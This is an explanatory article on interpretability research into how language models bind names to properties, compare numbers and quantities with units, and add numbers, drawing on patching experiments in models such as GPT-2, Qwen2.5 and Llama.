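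### What happens with longer lists

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extends the lists to 20 groups and finds that order alone no longer explains the answers. They distinguish three ways to retrieve a property:

- The **positional** mechanism looks for the property in a certain place in the list, such as the second pair.
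- The **lexical** mechanism looks for the property that goes with a certain name, such as Alice.
- The **reflexive** mechanism follows a pointer to a certain property, such as Peru, and works only if that property occurs in the text.

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Patching can separate them, as in this small example modelled on theirs. The first prompt pairs Alice with France, Bob with Thailand and Carol with Peru, in that order, and asks where Carol lives. The second pairs Bob with France, Alice with Peru and Carol with Thailand, and asks where Alice lives. To answer the second prompt, the positional mechanism must find the second pair, the lexical mechanism must find Alice's pair, and the reflexive mechanism must find Peru.

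The researcher now copies the last token's vector from the second run into the first, at a layer after the model has computed what to look for but before it retrieves the answer. The remaining layers then carry out that search on the first prompt.

| Mechanism | What the patched vector specifies | Answer from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | Thailand |
| Lexical | the pair with Alice | France |
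| Reflexive | Peru | Peru |

The example has a flaw, because "Peru" is also the answer to the first prompt without any patch. This is unavoidable with three pairs, since the three mechanisms' predictions cover every possible answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' illustration therefore has four pairs. The researcher could add that Dan lives in Norway to the end of both lists, and ask about Dan in the first prompt. The three predictions would stay the same, and "Norway" would mean that the patch had no effect.

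Another possible explanation for "Peru" is that the patched vector already contained the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer didn't occur in the first prompt. Patching should then produce the new answer only if the vector contains it, because a pointer would have nothing to point to. Patching at the usual layer didn't produce the new answer, but patching one layer later did, so the vector at the usual layer held a pointer.

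In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model's positional information seems to be less precise there. This would fit Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses tags that are too similar, if the tags for the middle of a long list are close together.

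The other mechanisms make up for some of the blur, and which one helps depends on what the question asks for. When the model reads "Alice lives in France", attention can carry "Alice" forward to the position of "France". The model can then use the name stored with the country to answer a later question about where Alice lives. This is the lexical mechanism. Attention can't carry "France" back to "Alice", so to answer "Who lives in France?" the model uses the reflexive mechanism, in which it first uses "France" to get a pointer to "Alice" and then follows it. When the question asked for the middle item in a group of three, the model used both mechanisms.

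To test whether these three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score that each item in the list receives after a patch:

score of item i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with i_P to allow for the blur in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights to the model's behaviour on one task and scored the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for a purely positional account that puts all the probability on a single item.

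That comparison makes the older, purely positional account look worse than it is. Assigning every item the same probability scored 0.50, so the account scores poorly mostly because its predictions are too certain. A blurred positional term alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for. Adding the lexical and reflexive terms improves on this, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The data are averages over 150 patches for each combination of places, so the formula describes the model's typical behaviour and would presumably predict single answers less well.

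The mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its proportions changed when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. In Gemma 2 2B, a total of about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

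Direct binding also looks less exceptional when compared with the lexical mechanism, because in both cases the model stores the earlier word itself at the later word's position and doesn't need an abstract tag to connect the two words. Neither study tests whether the two mechanisms are the same.

### Several properties for each name

A single tag for each pair isn't enough when a text gives several properties for each person. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, the model has to record both whose city Berlin is and in what respect. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), the proposed solution is a grid with one index for the entity and another for the relation:

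| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In a grid indexed by entity and relation, "Berlin" belongs in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2. Dai and colleagues looked for such a grid in the activations at the property tokens of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used a regression to find the directions that best predict the two indices, and could read both indices from as few as two to five dimensions in the middle layers. The properties formed a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions.

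Researchers tested whether the model uses the grid by asking it to complete an analogy, such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", worded so that the model could not find the answer by matching a phrase in the text. They then moved the activation for "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The further it was from its original cell, the less the model favoured "Berlin". Moving the relation index of "Perm" in the question by one step lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the next column. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

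When Dai and colleagues changed the order in which later sentences listed a person's properties, the relation indices mostly followed the order in which the text had first introduced the relations, so they don't simply count words. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions on the grid, so the otherwise abstract indices carry some meaning. The main experiments used synthetic texts, but Dai and colleagues could also identify the indices in a collection of real documents when the passages resembled the examples used to fit the grid. The experiments don't establish how the model builds the grid.

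The comparisons between subject areas bear more directly on reuse. A grid fitted to texts about cities, for example, often failed to identify the indices in texts about another subject. It worked much better after the researchers used the known indices to shift the activations for each cell by the average difference between the two subjects. They conclude that the grid has a consistent structure but lies in a different place for each subject. However, these separate shifts would move each cell towards its counterpart even if the two grids had different shapes, so the improvement is weaker evidence of a common structure than an improvement from a single shift of the whole grid would be.

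Feng and Steinhardt's transfer results support a common structure across tasks. They moved the differences between tags from one task to another, and subtracting one tag from another removes any constant shift between the tasks. The differences could therefore transfer from shapes to capitals even if the two tasks place their tags in separate regions of the activation space.

### How training produces binding

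Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a small transformer learns to bind variables to values. They trained it from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a last line that names the variable whose value the model must give. If the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the last line names w, the model has to follow the chain back to 2. Some chains have four steps, and the programs also contain distracting lines that don't affect the answer.

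The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned two heuristics, answering with the digit on the first line or the digit on the second. These often work because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%.

Patching the starting digit of a chain showed that, in the final model, attention heads in layers 6 to 9 pass the value along the chain from one line to the next, and heads in layer 11 take it to the output. One head in layer 8 handles both the second and the third step, so the model reuses at least this head within a single problem. The evidence is incomplete for the longest chains, where the researchers could not trace the value past the second step.

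The model kept its first-line heuristic. When the answer is on the first line, the earliest layers still move the digit straight to the final position, and the model uses the general procedure only when this shortcut would fail. A model can therefore have a general binding mechanism and still solve many binding problems without it.

Whether training produces a general mechanism seems to depend on the data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. They swapped the estimated tags and measured how often the answer changed to the other property. With a large vocabulary and tokens that could be either names or properties, the answer changed every time. The rate fell to 44% when each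 token had appeared in only one of the two roles in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A varied vocabulary makes it impractical to learn each combination separately, which presumably favors learning tags.

The type of network mattered much less. A plain multilayer perceptron also changed its answer every time, although it has no attention heads with which to look back at an earlier token. Li and Webb don't know how such a network carries out the binding. Exchanging tags successfully is therefore good evidence that a network represents pairs abstractly, but it shows little about how the network finds the answer.

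### One mechanism or a family?

Binding is better described as a few mechanisms than as one. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms specify different things and fail under different conditions. How much each contributes depends on the length of the text and the form of the question. Models also have shortcuts that avoid binding in easy cases.

Of this family of mechanisms, the positional mechanism has the strongest evidence of being reusable. Its tags still work when researchers move them between tasks about foods, shapes and countries, which would be unlikely if each task had its own tagging system. Some evidence suggests that the tasks share later steps too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the layer at which retrieval begins differs between models but stays the same across tasks within a model. Davies and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, traced the retrieval of variables'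 values in several arithmetic tasks to the same nine attention heads and one MLP block in LLaMA-13B.

With lookbacks, by contrast, a model has learned a similar procedure more than once rather than reusing one mechanism. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern three times in one model, but the lookback for who can see whom takes place in layers 24 to 31 and the one that fetches the answer in layers 52 to 56, so different heads must carry them out. The similarity still makes the model easier to explain.

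The details also differ between models. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which a property changes, so the model has to replace an old link with a new one. A small set of attention heads did this in both Gemma and Llama models. The binding information showed up clearly in both the queries and the keys of those heads in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama. Each model could reuse its own version across tasks, but a description of one model's heads may not apply to another's.

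The evidence is least developed on whether damaging the binding mechanism impairs only binding. Dai and colleagues showed that disturbing the grid harms binding more than disturbing random directions does. A stronger test would disable the tags and check whether the model can still do tasks that don't require binding, such as naming the capital of Thailand.

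## How does a model decide which of two quantities is larger?

After a model links each name to the right property, it may have to compare two of those properties, for example to say which of two people was born first. The same operation would work for years, prices, lengths and plain numbers, so comparison is an obvious candidate for a reusable mechanism. Researchers have traced it in most detail for written numbers.

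### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits each of these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so a sensible next token here is a two-digit number above 32.

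GPT-2's score was the total probability it gave to two-digit numbers above the start year, minus the total probability it gave to the rest. A score of 100% would mean all the probability went to possible end years. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, and its top prediction was a possible end year every time.

Path patching with a second set of prompts, in which the start year always ended in 01, identified the parts responsible. After patching, a part that normally raises the logits of numbers above 32 instead raises those of numbers above 01, which lowers the score. The resulting circuit has two stages.

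1. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the sentence to the start year. They write it into the residual stream at the end, where their output favours "32" itself more than any other token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 turn that signal into a preference for larger numbers. The block in layer 8 works mostly through the later blocks. The next two raise the logits of the numbers above 32. The last one raises only about the first 50 of them, which limits how long the war can last.

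When only the circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the altered one, the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it was −36.6%, meaning the model gave impossible end years more probability than possible ones.

No single neuron in these blocks computes "greater than", because each one can only raise or lower the scores of the same set of years by different amounts, while the correct cut-off depends on the start year. Hanna and colleagues examined the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 block and found that most had almost no effect. Together, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of the right pattern, and the pattern became sharper with the top 100 or 200.

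They also found that the start years lie in order in the activations that feed these MLP blocks. A comparison could use this order, but they couldn't show that the model does. Removing the dimensions that showed the order changed little. Even after they removed all the information about the start year that a linear method could find in the heads' output, the score was 64.7%. The MLP blocks might work as a lookup table that stores, for each start year, which numbers come later.

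### Where GPT-2 uses the circuit, and where it shouldn't

Hanna and colleagues then tried prompts with a similar format. In this table, YY stands for the two digits that vary. The percentages show how much of GPT-2's performance on each prompt remained when only the original circuit was working normally.

| Prompt | Prediction | Parts used |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers (right) | Same circuit, 98.8% |
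| "The price of that watch ranges from $17YY to $17" | Larger numbers (right) | Same circuit, 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers (right) | Same circuit, 67.8%, or 90.3% with an MLP block and two heads added |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers (wrong) | Same circuit |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers (wrong) | Same circuit |
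| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY again (wrong) | Different heads and MLP blocks |

When a prompt gives 1732 as the year a war ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, the circuit wrongly favors years after 1732, as if the start year had come first. It also responds to short lists of random four-digit numbers, which GPT-2 tends to continue with a larger number although nothing in the list calls for one. This tendency fades as the list gets longer and is gone by about 20 numbers. In the last prompt of the table, by contrast, the circuit would have given the right answer, but the model didn't use it.

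GPT-2 reuses the same parts to produce the answer for wars, prices and lists. The reuse is narrow, though, because every prompt stops partway through a number that the model has to finish, and none requires the model to choose the larger of two complete numbers. GPT-2 may have learned something closer to "continue with a larger number" than to a general comparison.

### Comparing two written numbers

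A later paper, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), studied the more common case in which the prompt contains both numbers. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. The prompt gave one example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two other numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

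In one of their patching trials, they took a prompt about 12 and 61 and replaced the activation representing the size of 12 with the one representing the size of 99 from a prompt about 99 and 61. The model answered "12". It had treated the first number as the larger one, then written the digits that were actually there. The model must therefore work out which position holds the maximum before it retrieves the number, much as it looks up a property by its place in a list.

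The full procedure goes as follows.

1. At the first number, the residual stream after layer 13 holds the number's size along a single direction, u.
2. In layer 14, one attention head (number 14) attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is. It copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where the size lies along a new direction, v₁.
3. The second number's size is already there, along another direction, v₂. The residual stream adds the two together.
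4. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to limited ranges of the two numbers. Some compare the numbers within a range, and others only register that the numbers fall in it.
5. Six neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these local results into a comparison that holds for the whole range. They respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller.
6. These neurons write the outcome along one direction in the residual stream. Later layers use it to write out the right number.

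The result of step 3 is

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. These functions rise with the number but are not straight lines.

We can picture x as a point on a map, where the first number determines how far east the point is and the second how far north. The pair 99 and 61 lies far to the east and moderately far north, while 61 and 99 lies moderately far east and far to the north. All the pairs in which the first number is larger fall on one side of a boundary, so the comparison is now easy to read off. This requires v₁ and v₂ to be different directions. If they were the same, the stream would hold only a single total, and 99 and 61 could look exactly like 61 and 99. v₁ and v₂ are almost at right angles, although the first number's size was much less clearly separated from the second's before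 head 14 moved it.

The model first makes local comparisons, which is slightly surprising because a single straight line across this map could separate the two cases. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's type of neuron, which has a gate that lets it respond only in certain regions of the map.

They found the 12 neurons by running attribution patching on all 37,888 neurons in the two MLP blocks and keeping those that ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. Holding these 12 neurons at their original values greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

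The next table gives interchange intervention accuracy, which here means the share of 400 trials in which the model wrote exactly the number the procedure predicts.

| Activation replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number at its own position (u) | 0.940 | not tested |
| Size of the first number in head 14's output (v₁) | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| Size of the second number (v₂) | 0.000 | 0.785 |
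| The plane that contains both sizes | 0.810 | 0.940 |
| The outcome after layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.650 |

The zeros are expected, because replacing the size of a number that hasn't changed should have no effect. The 0.460 for head 14 rises to 0.710 when the replacement covers everything along v₁ in the residual stream, so other parts of the model probably supply some of the information about the first number's size. The outcome direction came from trials in which the first number changed, which may be why it works less well for the second.

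It is harder to explain why replacing the *entire* vector at the first number, including its component along u, produced the predicted number in only 0.3% of trials. The rest of the vector may disrupt the answer by bringing in digits from the number it originally represented. When the researchers inserted the vector for 96 in place of the one for 20, the model answered "26". But they found u with distributed alignment search, so it may not be the direction the model normally uses. This doubt applies less to v₂, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. The head and the neurons also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the search alone.

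Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these parts are sufficient to change the answer. The model may have other ways to reach the answer if these parts are removed. In the patching trials, the numbers began with different digits and were at least ten apart, so the trials don't test how the model compares 61 and 64, which it does correctly.

### Why the curve is largely unused

The title of Hindupur and colleagues' paper refers to the curve that appears when you plot a language model's activations for 10, 11, 12 and so on. Other researchers have described the shape as a helix, which will matter for addition. Replacing one straight direction was still enough to change the answer in 94% of trials, which suggests that the model doesn't compare numbers by moving along the curve.

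This is probably because comparison only needs order. On a spiral staircase, you can tell which of two people is further up from their heights, but not from their angles, because people on different floors can be at the same angle. Similarly, a circle that represents the last digit helps with addition, but it puts 12 and 62 at the same point, so it can't show which is larger.

A model can have both a curved representation and a straight one, and use whichever suits the task. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to quantities that have an order and don't repeat. Curved representations seem to be involved in some other tasks, such as counting characters to decide where to break a line.

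The GPT-2 study found ordered number representations but couldn't show that they affected the model's output. This result shows that they do in Qwen2.5, at least for this prompt.

### Three numbers

When the model compares three numbers, it records at each number after the first whether that number is the largest so far. For example, if the prompt asks for the maximum of 40, 70 and 55, the model records at 70 that 70 is the largest so far, and at 55 that 55 is not.

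- At 70, the model uses the two-number procedure and records "yes".
- At 55, the stream holds the sizes of all three numbers along three directions. Neurons again compare them locally and then globally, and the model records "no".
- At the last token before the answer, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum and brings the recorded results together.

The formula simply gains a term:

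x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) + v₃f₃(y₃)

Head 14 in layer 14 still copies the first number, and head 18 copies the second. A "no" at the third number doesn't by itself show which earlier number was larger. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the records from last to first and stop at the first "yes", which would give 70 here. They haven't tested this or worked out how the layer 20 head finds the right position.

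The evidence is also weaker than for two numbers. In some cases, patching rarely changed the answer, so the researchers measured how much the logits shifted instead. Changing the second number had little effect at the third number's position, which fits the idea that the model had already processed the second number.

### Comparing facts about people and places

A model may have to compare numbers that are not in the prompt. To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", for example, it must first recall both birth years. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They used birth years, death years and the latitudes of places, and included only people and places for which the model could state the number.

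They fitted a regression that predicts each number from the activations at the last token of the name. With five components, it explained more than 80% of the variation for all three properties. They then moved the activation at the second name along the first component, as if to give that person a later or earlier birth year, and counted how often the model's yes-or-no answer changed. For birth and death years, this changed many more answers than moving the activation in a random direction. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers, presumably because the model had already used the information before the later layers.

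Recalled years, like written numbers, lie along a direction that affects the comparison. Later layers could therefore use the same mechanism for a remembered year and a printed one. But El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each property, and didn't test whether the direction for birth years also changes answers about death years. They also counted any change of answer as a success, even if the new answer was the opposite of what the altered year implied.

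The latitude results cast doubt on whether the model has a general procedure for comparing any numbers stored along a line. The model could output the latitudes, and the regression could recover them from its activations. But even with the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered only 56% of questions about which place is further north, compared with about 75% for birth and death years and 50% for guessing. The intervention was barely more effective than using a random direction. Either the model has no general comparison procedure, or this question often fails to trigger it.

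The researchers repeated the birth-year experiment on Mistral-7B and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that compares two-digit numbers perfectly. Interventions in the earlier layers again changed the answers. However, Qwen scored at most 58% on the birth-year comparisons, and below 10% on some prompts. Scoring so far below chance suggests that it often failed to give a plain yes or no, so its results are weak evidence of how it compares years when it answers correctly.

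### Quantities with units

A length of 110 cm is smaller than 1.2 m, even though the number 110 is larger than 1.2. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied comparisons like this in five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They used metric and imperial units of length and mass.

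They measure how close a comparison is by its margin on a logarithmic scale:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units in a common base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. With metres as the base unit, the example gives

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04.

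The numerals contribute +1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and the units contribute −2 in favour of 1.2 m. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All the models were accurate when the margin was large, but much less accurate as it approached zero. Sasaki and colleagues sorted the questions by numeral difference and unit difference and found that the errors were concentrated where the two nearly cancel out, as they do here.

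A model might answer such questions in at least two ways. It could convert both quantities to a common scale, getting 1.1 and 1.2, and compare those. Or it could compare the numerals with each other and the units with each other, and then weigh the two results. To distinguish between these methods, Sasaki and colleagues measured the model's preference, defined as the difference between the average log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the two possible answers. They tested how well simple regressions could predict this preference from different cues.

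The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Cues | All questions | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Thresholds on each numeral and unit separately | 0.714 | 0.077 |
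| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Thresholds on the numeral and unit differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |

A threshold is a yes-or-no cue such as "the first numeral is more than 100 times the second". These crude cues predict the model's preferences better than the margin that determines the right answer does, and far better near the boundary. This is the main evidence that the model relies on heuristics.

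The score of 0.022 makes the exact account look worse than it should, because the researchers fitted each regression to questions with all kinds of margins and then tested it on the close ones. A straight line fitted this way predicts almost no preference near zero, so even a model that compared lengths perfectly and gave firm answers would get a low score. The score of 0.749 can't be dismissed in the same way, because when the units differ, knowing which numeral is larger barely helps to answer a close question. Some of that score may come from pairs with the same unit, where the larger numeral always belongs to the larger length. But the model does make errors near the boundary, and the cues fit those errors.

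Sasaki and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They searched for two subspaces at the last token of the second unit, one for the numeral difference and one for the unit difference, and replaced each with its value from a different question. They correctly predicted whether the answer would change in about 88% of trials at layer 8 and 94% at layer 16, compared with 50% by chance. Subspaces for the two converted lengths did consistently worse.

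This supports the view that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units. It's weaker evidence that the comparison is crude, because the prediction in these trials was that the model would add the two differences exactly. Their sum is the true margin, so a precise procedure could also work this way. The researchers say their account doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism.

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem. When a Qwen3 reasoning model was asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it first wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm, then chose the larger number. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also wrote that the second length was tiny. Models therefore use the heuristics when they must answer immediately, but the heuristics may not limit what they can do with more steps.

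### Do the two accounts conflict?

Qwen2.5 seems to compare numbers with an exact procedure, while the Qwen3 and Olmo models seem to compare lengths using rough cues. Since these are different models, both findings could be true without telling us much about each other. But there are some reasons to think the two accounts are compatible even within one model.

Closeness alone doesn't explain the errors. The lengths in the example differ by about 9%, while Qwen2.5 correctly compares 98 with 99, which differ by about 1%. The questions about units are harder because their numerals range from 0.001 to almost 10,000 and have three decimal places, and the model has to combine each numeral with a unit. An exact procedure for two-digit whole numbers may not work for these questions.

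The exact procedure is also made up of heuristics, which Sasaki and colleagues define as rules that give the wrong answer for at least one possible input. A layer 14 neuron that compares numbers only within a certain range is a heuristic by this definition, and so is each of the GPT-2 neurons that favours a fixed set of years. Together, the neurons in Qwen2.5 cover all the two-digit numbers well enough to give the right answer every time. So a comparator may differ from a bag of heuristics partly in how completely its heuristics cover the inputs.

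A good comparator might even cause the errors with units. The procedure in Qwen2.5 determines which number is larger and doesn't need to record by how much. Suppose a model used such a procedure on the numerals and something similar on the units to compare 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres. It would find that 110 is larger than 1.2 and that a metre is larger than a centimetre, but not whether the factor of about 92 between the numerals is larger than the factor of 100 between the units. That would produce roughly the pattern that Sasaki and colleagues found, in which one can predict most of the model's preferences from only which numeral and which unit is larger.

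Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on prompts that ask a model to compare two numbers. Some probes estimated each number's size separately, but comparing these estimates identified the larger number no better than chance when the two were within about 15% of each other. Probes trained directly to identify the larger number did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. The activations also contained information about how much larger it was. These results suggest that models compute a comparison that is more accurate than the size estimates a probe can recover, though a probe can't show that the model uses this information.

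The idea that one comparator serves both tasks is therefore speculative, but researchers could test it with existing methods. They could copy the model's internal result from comparing two plain numbers into its processing of a question about lengths. If the model reuses its comparator, the inserted result should change the answer when both lengths are in centimetres. When one length is in metres, the inserted result should have the same effect as changing which numeral is larger, even if that makes the answer wrong.

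## How does a model add two numbers?

Comparing two numbers only requires determining their order, but adding them requires an exact result. A model can't have memorized all the answers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time. There are around 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than its training data could contain. In most of the experiments below, the model had to answer without writing out any working.

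### From the operands to the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how information moves through GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. For a prompt such as "7 + 9 =", the information moves in three stages.

1. At the tokens "7" and "9", early layers process each number separately. The MLP block in the first layer matters most.
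2. Attention, mainly in layers 11 to 18, brings information about both numbers and the plus sign to the last token.
3. At the last token, MLP blocks around layer 20 combine this information and write the result into the residual stream.

The evidence for the last stage comes from two experiments by Stolfo and colleagues. They patched activations between questions with different answers, then between questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A block that carries the original numbers should matter in both experiments, but a block that carries just the result should matter only in the first. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the MLP blocks in the second half of the network, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP blocks when the answers differed and 4.4% when they were the same. Three other models showed a similar drop. The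 attention blocks mattered about equally in both experiments, as expected if they carry the numbers.

These late MLP blocks matter less when GPT-J only has to retrieve a number from the prompt, where their share was 8.7%. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 entries of the layer 19 MLP block's output by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 were the same for arithmetic in digits and in number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the model seems to process "7" and "seven" partly with the same components. The overlap between arithmetic and number retrieval was 22% to 23%.

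Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, later found the same route in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads each copied information from one position to the last token, where a probe could read the answer from layer 16 onwards. But the route doesn't explain how the MLP blocks turn 7 and 9 into 16. Researchers have tried to explain this step by studying how the model represents the numbers.

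### Digits as positions on circles

A model's mistakes are some evidence of how it represents numbers. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and Levy and Geva found that a model that gets such a sum wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If the model stored the total as a single, slightly noisy quantity, most errors would be close to the right answer. Errors in a single digit suggest that it represents the digits separately.

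They trained probes to find a circle for each digit, on which the digit *d* has the position

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

The digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 0 next to both 1 and 9. The probes identified every digit of a number they hadn't seen in training 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. This is more surprising for Llama, which reads any number up to 999 as a single token. Probes for digits in other bases mostly scored below 20%, and a probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

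The causal evidence is weaker. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the answer to 325. The model gave the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, although about half of its answers were close. A similar intervention along a straight line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles evidently affect the answer, but the model probably also has other information about the number.

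### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine circles with a straight line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and propose that a model represents a number *a* as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The first of the nine values in the brackets is the number itself. The other eight, called Fourier features, are its coordinates on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix C gives each value a direction in the residual stream. A line and one circle would trace an ordinary helix, but here four circles share one line.

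To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the vector at the first number with a vector for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the answer the new number would give.

| Replacement vector | Increase in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix formula | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
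| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix uses only nine values but has 86% of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

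The same representation works almost as well for subtraction. When the task was to subtract 23, the helix scored 7.05, compared with 7.45 for the full vector. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full vector and 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation. The model may therefore use additional structure for multiplication.

### Adding by rotation

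Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward 9 hours from 7 o'clock takes it to 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their proposed procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained to do this kind of arithmetic. For 7 + 9, the angles are as follows.

| Period | Angle for 7 | Angle for 9 | Total | What it says about the sum |
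|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 432°, or 72° | It is 1 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 324° | 576°, or 216° | Its last digit is 6 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 32.4° | 57.6° | It is about 16 |

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 216 degrees means a last digit of 6. But 6, 16 and 26 all share that position. The line and the circle of period 100 separate them by giving an estimate of size. Any estimate between 11 and 21 is closest to 16, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still lead to 16.

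The circle of period 100 would be enough by itself if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 16 into 15 or 17. On the circle of period 2, odd and even numbers are 180 degrees apart. The circles with small periods make the answer exact, so the circle of period 100 and the line only have to be roughly right.

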